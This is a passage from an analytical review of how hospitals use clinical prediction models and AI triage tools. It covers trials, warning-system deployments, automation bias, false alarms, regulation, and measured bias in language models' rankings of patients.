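| Clinicians with the model's output | 16 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Language models alone | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Language models with the model's output | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each result is one forecaster's sensitivity and specificity for one outcome. The clinicians' average Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.33 to 0.45, and the language models' rose by a similar amount. Unlike the kidney and psychosis studies, this one suggests that people can use a model's score to do better than the model itself.

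A panel this small can't establish that. The published indices imply that ten of the 20 patients were on a ventilator, so a single changed answer moves the index for that outcome by 0.1. The average gain is about one extra correct answer per clinician for each outcome. The changes also varied widely. One clinician's ventilation index fell from 0.22 to zero, and Claude's rose from 0.30 to 0.80 while its index for death fell. The clinicians judged the same cases twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look.

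### Trusting the model too much or too little

People can misuse advice by following a system even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias, or by neglecting good advice. A study can measure both errors if clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. In this invented example, a doctor and a model each answer yes or no for 100 patients.

| Before the doctor sees the model's answer | Patients | Mistake to count afterwards |
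|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 60 | |
| Only the doctor is right | 10 | She switches to the model's answer (automation bias) |
| Only the model is right | 20 | She keeps her own answer (neglect of good advice) |
| Both are wrong | 10 | |

The doctor is right about 70 patients and the model about 80. If she adopts the model's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of which is right, she gets 75 right. If she always adopts it, she gets 80, the same as the model. To do better than the model, she has to adopt its answer more often when she is wrong than when she is right. If she does so in 18 of the 20 disagreements where the model is right and 5 of the 10 where she is right, she gets 83. In the psychosis study, participants changed their estimates in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one, so seeing the model's estimates did not help them.

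Research on chest X-rays has found that radiologists can give AI predictions too much weight or too little. Parikh and colleagues cite a study of 140 radiologists who did worse after seeing inaccurate AI predictions. At a 2026 conference, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described an experiment with 227 radiologists in which the AI had a higher AUROC than 78% of them. AI help did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave the AI's output too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and uncertain advice from the AI made radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

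Hospitals can't rely on explanations to fix this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's answer nor stating its confidence made a significant difference on average. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. With explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31 standard deviations). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (+0.30). Only 24 of the 370 results had both, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the benefit of adding feedback is promising but not established.

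It is still plausible, because nobody can learn when to distrust a model without seeing it fail. Some wards can provide this feedback more easily than others. A nurse who predicts deterioration within a day can find out the next day whether the prediction was right, but an oncologist who predicts survival may wait months. Treatment can also make the feedback misleading, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if treatment prevents the deterioration.

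### Before or after the clinician commits

A hospital can show clinicians the model's score before or after they make their own estimate. The best direct comparison of the two orders comes from diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians used a chatbot customised for collaboration. Those who saw its opinion before forming their own scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who saw it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (p = 0.22). This suggests that the order doesn't matter much for accuracy, at least with a tool that people can question.

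Whether clinicians make their own estimate before seeing the model's matters more when the two will be combined or compared. Once a doctor has seen the model's estimate of 8%, her own estimate partly reflects it, so a formula that averages the two counts the model twice. Her errors will also correlate more strongly with the model's, which makes averaging less useful. A hospital that always shows the score first also loses the data it needs to check whether its clinicians have information that the model doesn't use.

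Asking for the doctor's estimate first also has drawbacks. It takes time, and a doctor who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Parikh and colleagues suspect that this reluctance is one reason the oncologists' decisions barely changed. In an emergency, an alarm should appear without waiting for the doctor to enter an estimate.

A reasonable compromise is to collect first estimates when clinicians are already assessing patients, such as at a nursing handover or on a ward round, and to use a random sample of patients if including everyone is too much work. For each patient, the hospital needs to record the clinician's first estimate, the model's estimate at the same moment, the clinician's final estimate and the outcome. It can then calculate the correlation between the clinicians' and the model's errors, fit the weights, and count how often staff abandoned a correct estimate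 for the model's or kept an incorrect one.

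## Whether better predictions justify informing or replacing doctors

An accurate score improves care only if staff learn something from it in time, they act on it, and the action works. Researchers can test all of this at once by comparing patients whose staff had the score with patients whose staff did not. Few such studies exist, and several of the large ones were not randomized.

### Randomised trials of simple rules

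Diagnostic rules, the short formulas that were mostly about as accurate as doctors, have been tested in trials the longest. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 trials, covering 14 conditions, that randomly assigned patients or clinicians to care with or without a rule.

The results were mixed. In five trials on sore throat, rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 14% (95% confidence interval 1% to 25%). In three trials on feverish children who might have a serious bacterial infection, rules did not improve care. Five trials on appendicitis found 32% fewer unnecessary operations with rules, but the difference could be due to chance, and the one trial that counted perforated appendixes found no difference. The Ottawa Ankle Rules, which help decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, reduced X-rays in a trial where doctors used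 them alongside their examination. In another trial, staff used the same rules to sort patients on arrival, but this did not shorten patients' time in the department.

Most of the trials measured decisions, such as whether to prescribe or operate, and few measured patients' health. Sanders and colleagues also rated most of them as having a high or unclear risk of bias on at least three of six criteria. Contamination is a common problem. A doctor who treats patients in both groups may remember the rule when she is supposed to be working without it, which makes the rule look less useful than it is.

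Doctors could ignore the rule's recommendation in all but two of these trials, both Argentine, which tested a score for bacterial pneumonia. Across these and a third pneumonia trial, rules led to fewer antibiotic prescriptions without worse outcomes. The Argentine trials are the closest the review comes to replacing a doctor's decision with a formula, but they involved less risk than decisions about intensive care. An outpatient who goes without antibiotics can come back the next day, whereas a patient whom a score wrongly keeps out of intensive care may die before the mistake is corrected.

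### Warning systems in real care

Studies of severity scores are larger, and several measure deaths. Verma's team installed a warning system called CHARTwatch on the general medical ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, where the team's model had matched clinicians in an earlier test. The system alerts staff when a patient is at high risk of unexpected death or transfer to intensive care. According to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26%.

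Deaths can fall after a new system launches for other reasons, such as new staff or a mild flu season, so the researchers also followed wards that had no alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, lists 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to the comparison wards. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change on the comparison wards from the change on the ward with alerts. In an invented example, if deaths fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with alerts and from 2.0% to 1.8% without them, the estimated benefit is 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5. The 26% is the change on the ward with alerts, so it overstates the benefit if deaths on the other wards fell too.

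The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast, notes that the study also left out palliative patients. That makes sense because the alerts are meant to prevent avoidable deaths. But an alert may prompt a doctor to discuss the end of life earlier, and if the patient then chooses palliative care, their death may not be counted. Researchers can check for this by also reporting deaths from all causes among all patients.

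Two other studies tested the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into Epic's record software. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where a score above a threshold alerted nurses and doctors. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. A patient's score can easily vary by a point or two by chance, so the two groups should be alike except for the alert. The alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. This estimate applies to patients near the threshold and may not hold for the sickest ones.

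In New Jersey, the hospital group RWJBarnabas Health sent alerts from the same index straight to its rapid response teams, the critical care staff who come to patients on ordinary wards. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises the study, led by Thomas Nahass, of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the system went live, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

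The raw figures imply that the odds of death fell by 24%, compared with 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so some of the raw fall came from a change in the patients. Other changes may explain some of the rest. For example, if staff began to measure vital signs more often, more patients with mild illness would cross the high-risk threshold at some point, and the death rate in the high-risk group would fall without anyone being saved. Training and other electronic alerts were also introduced with the score, and Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to the partnership around the algorithm.

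The single-hospital study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while in New Jersey a call was the intended effect. Both choices are defensible, because an alert that brings a nurse and a doctor to the bedside early may make a formal call unnecessary, while an alert that goes to the rapid response team is itself a reason for a call. Readers therefore can't compare the two results, and would do better to look at deaths and cardiac arrests separately. The Epic index is also less accurate than NEWS, the free points table, at predicting deterioration, so the gains, if they are real, didn't depend on having the most accurate score.

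*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomised trial in Taiwan, has the strongest design in this group. A model read patients' electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and predicted their risk of death. Physicians of patients in the intervention group received the report and a warning if the risk was high. The trial included 15,965 patients under 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% in the control group died, a difference of about one death for every 143 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the reduction was only just statistically significant.

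The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk tracings (hazard ratio 0.69), as one would expect if the warnings caused it, since only high-risk tracings triggered a warning. These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. The most striking figure, a fall in cardiac deaths from 2.4% to 0.2% in the high-risk group, is the least reliable, because its wide interval (0.01 to 0.56) suggests only one or two such deaths among patients with alerts. Because patients were randomised individually, one physician could have patients in both groups. A physician who became more watchful because of the alerts would have treated the control patients better too, so the true effect may be larger.

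The other large randomised trial tested CONCERN, the system that turns nurses' charting patterns into a score. According to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, 0.55% of patients died on units with the score and 0.95% on units without it, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. The same summary describes the results of warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests as mixed.

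| System | How researchers compared patients | Patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARTwatch, Toronto | Before and after, with comparison wards | 13,649 admissions, plus 8,470 for comparison | 26% fewer unexpected deaths |
| Epic index, one hospital | Just above and just below the alert threshold | 9,938 | 10.4 points fewer calls, transfers or arrests |
| Epic index, New Jersey | Before and after | 23,132 at high risk | Deaths 18.6%, down from 23.1% |
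| AI-read heart tracings, Taiwan | Randomised patients | 15,965 | Deaths 3.6% against 4.3% |
| CONCERN, United States | Randomised hospital units | About 60,000 admissions | Deaths 0.55% against 0.95% |

Developers' interests are a reason for caution here, as they were in the accuracy studies. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, several of the Taiwanese trial's authors declared that they benefit financially from the heart-tracing system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluated, at several sites, the economics of TriageGO, a tool that suggests an urgency level to emergency triage nurses. Andrew Taylor, who worked on the evaluation, has also studied the tool's effects on care. Three of the paper's eight authors work for Danaher Diagnostics. Hospitals should give more weight to tests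 by people who don't stand to gain from the results.

### False alarms and who answers them

Every alarm takes staff time to check, including the correct ones. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of six studies which found that staff had to check 4.9 patients for each true case of deterioration with statistical models and 7.1 with points-based scores. The statistical models were clearly better, but about four in five of their alarms were still false.

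A better model can also increase the workload if the hospital uses its accuracy to catch more patients. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, estimated that AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 emergency visits and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more. In a department with 200 visits a day, that is 88 to 277 fewer missed patients a year, for one or two extra false escalations a day. Most departments would accept that trade-off, but the figures are projections, untested in practice, that depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where staff set the cut-off.

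The workload also depends on who receives the alarms. At Duke University Hospital, a deterioration system sends an average of 8.7 notifications a day to one charge nurse on the patient response team, according to DIHI, the university's institute for health innovation. By one count it had sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay. At 15 minutes each, the notifications would take the nurse over two hours a day. The New Jersey hospitals first made their alerts less sensitive, then sent them to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Sending all the alarms to one team lets it learn how often they are false, which a ward nurse who sees one a week cannot do.

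A hospital may also do better to use a complex model only for some patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of 2,080,765 hospital encounters in Denmark. The study compared how well NEWS and a model that also used laboratory results and medical history predicted death within 24 hours.

| Patients | Extra deaths the model correctly predicted, per 10,000 |
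|---|---|
| All | At most 1.9 |
| NEWS 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 |

Yesil concludes that hospitals should use complex models only for high-risk patients. That follows if the aim is to predict more deaths, but English hospitals already send a team with critical care skills to anyone with a NEWS of 7 or more. So the model's extra accuracy is greatest among patients whom staff are already supposed to see urgently. It could help the team decide whom to see first or when to return, but it would add few patients to their urgent list.

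### From accuracy to replacement

The argument for replacing clinicians' predictions usually starts with accuracy, but it needs several more premises:

1. The model predicts the outcome better than the clinician does.
2. It also does so in the hospital that will use it.
3. The decision depends on that prediction alone.
4. The model stays accurate when no clinician is producing its data.
5. Someone answers for its errors.

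Good evidence shows that algorithms predict more accurately than clinicians in some tasks. Besides the error gaps in the comparison studies, Ashour and El-Banna found four emergency department studies in which AI-assisted models had an AUROC 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage. Nurses' triage also leaves room for improvement. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5,315,176 visits to 21 American emergency departments, where nurses had used a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. The level was wrong in 32.2% of visits, with the level too urgent in 28.9% and not urgent enough in 3.3%, or about 176,000 visits. Only about two-thirds of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention had been placed in the most urgent group.

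The objection is that nurses' triage mistakes don't prove that any particular model is better. The audit judged each triage level by the care the patient turned out to need, which a nurse can't know when the patient arrives, and a model would also make mistakes by that standard. In the Toronto and Decision2Care studies, clinicians did about as well as the model.

Statistics can partly show whether the advantage will hold in another hospital. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four emergency department models that predicted critical care or deterioration and got an AUROC of 0.874. Their prediction interval, the range in which the result from a new setting would probably fall, was 0.80 to 0.92. Even an AUROC of 0.80 is useful, but many of the studies did not report calibration or test the model elsewhere. This evidence supports testing a model locally before using it widely, as the New Jersey group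 did. It tried the index at one hospital and adjusted the alerts before installing the system at the other ten.

Some decisions do depend on little more than a prediction. If a nurse has time to recheck five of 30 patients before lunch, a list in order of risk is most of what she needs, and a manager who is planning beds needs only the expected number of admissions. Treatment is different because the sickest patient isn't always the one who gains most:

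gain from treatment = risk × share of the risk that treatment removes − harm from treatment

Suppose intensive care does harm equal to 3 percentage points of risk. A man with advanced cancer has a 40% risk of dying, and intensive care would reduce it by a twentieth, or 2 points. A woman with an infection has a 10% risk, and intensive care would halve it, a reduction of 5 points. She should be admitted and he shouldn't, although his risk is four times hers. His own wishes may also settle the matter without any calculation. A model that predicts only the outcome estimates the risk, but not how much of it treatment would remove or how much harm treatment would do. To estimate how much treatment helps different patients, researchers need trials or natural experiments like the one with emergency shifts.

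Replacing the clinician may also remove some of the model's inputs. The case for a model working alone is strongest when its data come from instruments. The Taiwanese model came close because it read a tracing, although someone still had to order it. The Epic index, by contrast, uses nursing assessments, and the Mount Sinai model used the triage nurse's own urgency level. If a hospital employed fewer nurses because the model predicted well, the model would have less data to use. Developers can estimate the loss of accuracy beforehand by retraining the model without any input that depends on a person's judgement. They can't use old records to find out how patients would fare with fewer people looking at them.

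### Who answers for an error

Hospitals already rely on machines whose work no doctor repeats, such as the laboratory analysers that count white cells. The manufacturer is responsible for defects in the analyser, and the laboratory is responsible for maintaining it and checking it against samples with known values. A supporter of replacement can argue that a severity model could have the same arrangement. However, a wrong risk estimate is harder to identify than a wrong cell count, even after the outcome is known. If a patient with an estimated 5% risk of death dies, the estimate may still have been right.

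American and European law both treat software differently according to its purpose, and American law also considers whether a professional can check its reasoning. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
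- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

NEWS meets these conditions easily, because anyone can add up the points. AI-read heart tracings fail the first condition, and a neural network that displays only a number has difficulty meeting the last. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration interpreted the exemption narrowly, excluding software that gives the probability of a specific condition or warns of an emergency. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026. Developers of software outside the exemption generally need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it.

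In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess devices in all three classes. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in such devices as high-risk, along with emergency patient triage systems. Developers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. The EU has since moved to postpone both dates, so a hospital should check which ones now apply to a product.

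EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A patient harmed by a defective model can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but normally has to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

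These rules cover the developer's duties more fully than the doctor's. Ordinary malpractice law, which differs between countries and American states, still applies to a doctor who follows a wrong score or overrides a correct one. The doctor can therefore bear most of the blame despite being the person least able to inspect the model. A hospital can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who sets the cut-off, who responds to an alarm, who reviews errors, and who can switch the system off.

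### Does a clinician in the loop always help?

Many people who reject replacement assume that a model is safe as long as a clinician makes the final decision. The best support for this is that clinicians often know things the model doesn't, as the emergency doctors in the swap test did. A clinician can also notice that a blood pressure reading of 40 came from a loose cuff. In every deployment with fewer deaths, staff examined patients before treatment.

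But those deployments compared clinicians who had a score with clinicians who did not. None tested a score alone, so they can't show how much the clinician added. In studies that compared people alone, AI alone, and people with AI help, the people with AI help did worse on average than the better of the other two. At Mount Sinai, combining the nurses' admission predictions with the model's did no better than the model alone, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The model already had the nurses' urgency levels and notes, so their yes-or-no predictions may have added little.

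Advice may also have little effect on the doctor's thinking. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model is now old, and the study tested diagnosis rather than severity prediction, but the result suggests that giving doctors a capable system does not ensure that they use it well.

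A clinician who reviews a model's predictions is useful when she has information the model lacks, enough time to consider it, and the authority to act on it. A nurse who visits a patient after an alert has all three. A doctor who approves 200 predictions an hour from a screen has only the authority. At 18 seconds per prediction, her approval adds delay but very little safety, and the hospital would be wrong to treat it as proof that someone had checked the prediction.

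Hospitals can measure whether clinicians improve on a model by following up the patients for whom they override it. In an invented example, a model assigns urgency levels to 1,000 patients, and nurses raise the level for 60 and lower it for 40. Nine of the 60 turn out to need urgent care, as do three of the 40. Overall, the overrides catch six more patients who need urgent care (9 − 3) and add 14 false alarms, because the nurses raised the level for 51 patients who didn't need it and lowered it for 37 who didn't. Those overrides are clearly worth having. If only two of the 60 had needed urgent care, the overrides would have missed one more such patient than they caught, and the hospital should look at why. Because treatment can prevent the outcome, hospitals should count the care patients needed as well as what happened to them.

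### Four ways to use a prediction

The terms "informing" and "replacing" are too broad for deciding what evidence a hospital needs. Grouping the uses of an algorithm by what happens if nobody intervenes is more helpful.

| Use | What the software does | Example | Evidence a hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background ranking | Puts patients in order on a list | Which patients a nurse rechecks first | Accuracy on recent local patients, in total and by group, and waiting times for patients low on the list |
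| Advice | Shows a score or alert, and staff decide | CHARTwatch, AI-read heart tracings | A controlled comparison of patients' outcomes, and a count of alarms |
| Default that staff may override | Makes a choice that stands unless staff change it | An urgency level already filled in for the triage nurse | As for advice, plus follow-up of accepted and overridden choices |
| Action without review | Acts before anyone has checked | Cancelling overnight checks for low-risk patients | A randomised trial showing that patients do no worse, plus continuing checks on a random sample |

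#### Background ranking

Ranking patients can do harm even if staff eventually get to everyone, because moving one patient up a list moves others down, and staff have little reason to question an order that nobody presented as a decision. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested how easily irrelevant details could change such an order when a language model produces it (*Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). The team used emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models then chose which patient in each pair should have priority.

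Given neutral clinical information, each of the three models chose the patient who later deteriorated in well over half of comparisons. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again, running 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). The models switched to the other, less ill patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons when the detail was frequent emergency department visits, and in up to 9.5% when it was a history of psychiatric emergencies.

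The wording also mattered, with more stigmatising phrases causing more harmful switches. "17 visits in the past 12 months" caused more than "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" caused more than "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy". The differences ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The paired phrases don't describe exactly the same facts, since a patient who used heroin today differs medically from one on maintenance treatment. But all these patients went on to deteriorate, so any detail that moved them down was misleading for them.

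Adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm, but that is reassuring only for these models and records. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' triage choices differed by patients' sex and race. A 2024 US government rule required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by decision tools on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. Being a frequent visitor isn't on that list, so a hospital that checked only the protected groups would have missed one of the largest effects in the Dallas experiment.

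The experiment is limited because its highest percentages come from the worst combinations of model and hospital, and a real queue has more than two people. The study also didn't measure how often triage nurses make the same mistake. They may well make it, since staff often take patients known as "frequent flyers" less seriously, and Basu's audit found that nurses gave Black patients too low an urgency level about 19% more often than White patients. A biased model may therefore be no worse than the staff who use it. But its bias affects every list it produces, whereas patients who see a second nurse may be assessed more fairly. A hospital can, however, repeat the Dallas test on a model in an afternoon, change the summaries the model receives, and test again, which is much harder to do with people.

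#### Advice

A hospital that interrupts its staff with an algorithm's advice should have evidence that patients benefit. Getting that evidence can take a large trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, as in Taiwan, a trial needs about 12,000 patients in each group. If the hospital randomises whole wards to avoid contamination between the groups, it needs more, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

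Researchers sometimes choose an earlier step as the outcome because measuring it requires fewer patients or less time. Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, describes one that began recruiting in February 2026 and aims for 150,000 participants at eight sites. Its main outcome is how quickly staff measure vital signs after a risk score rises. Staff must notice the score for it to help patients, and a faster check would show that they did, but a patient may be just as well off with a check an hour later. With 150,000 participants, the trial should also be able to measure deaths.

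#### Defaults

Unlike advice, a default severity level stands unless the nurse changes it, so on a busy night the model's choice will often go through without anyone looking at it. Evidence for using a default should therefore come from a trial in which staff saw it in the form the hospital plans to use. A study in which nurses first wrote down their own level would overestimate how often they catch the model's mistakes.

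Hospitals should also consider overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately. Levels assigned with the Emergency Severity Index were too urgent nearly nine times as often as they were not urgent enough, which may be a sensible balance. A model trained to choose the right level as often as possible could become more accurate overall by correcting many of the over-urgent levels, but miss more dangerously ill patients. One safeguard is to let the model raise a patient's urgency by default but allow only a person to lower it.

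#### Action without review

The New Jersey alert software already takes a small action automatically, summoning a rapid response team without asking a doctor. A false alarm leads at worst to a wasted visit, because the team examines the patient before acting. But if a model wrongly cancels a patient's overnight checks, nobody does the checks that would have revealed the error. So whether software adds or removes care matters at least as much as whether it acts automatically.

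The more harm that wrongly removing care could cause, the more evidence a hospital needs before letting a system do it. As a rough guide, if a system makes n decisions in a row without a serious miss, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 3 / n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A hospital that will tolerate one serious miss in 1,000 patients therefore needs 3,000 consecutive decisions with none, and for one in 10,000 it needs 30,000. It has to look for misses among patients whom the system sent home or stopped checking, because these patients produce few records. After the system goes live, staff should keep checking a random sample of these patients as before, to catch misses and keep collecting data.
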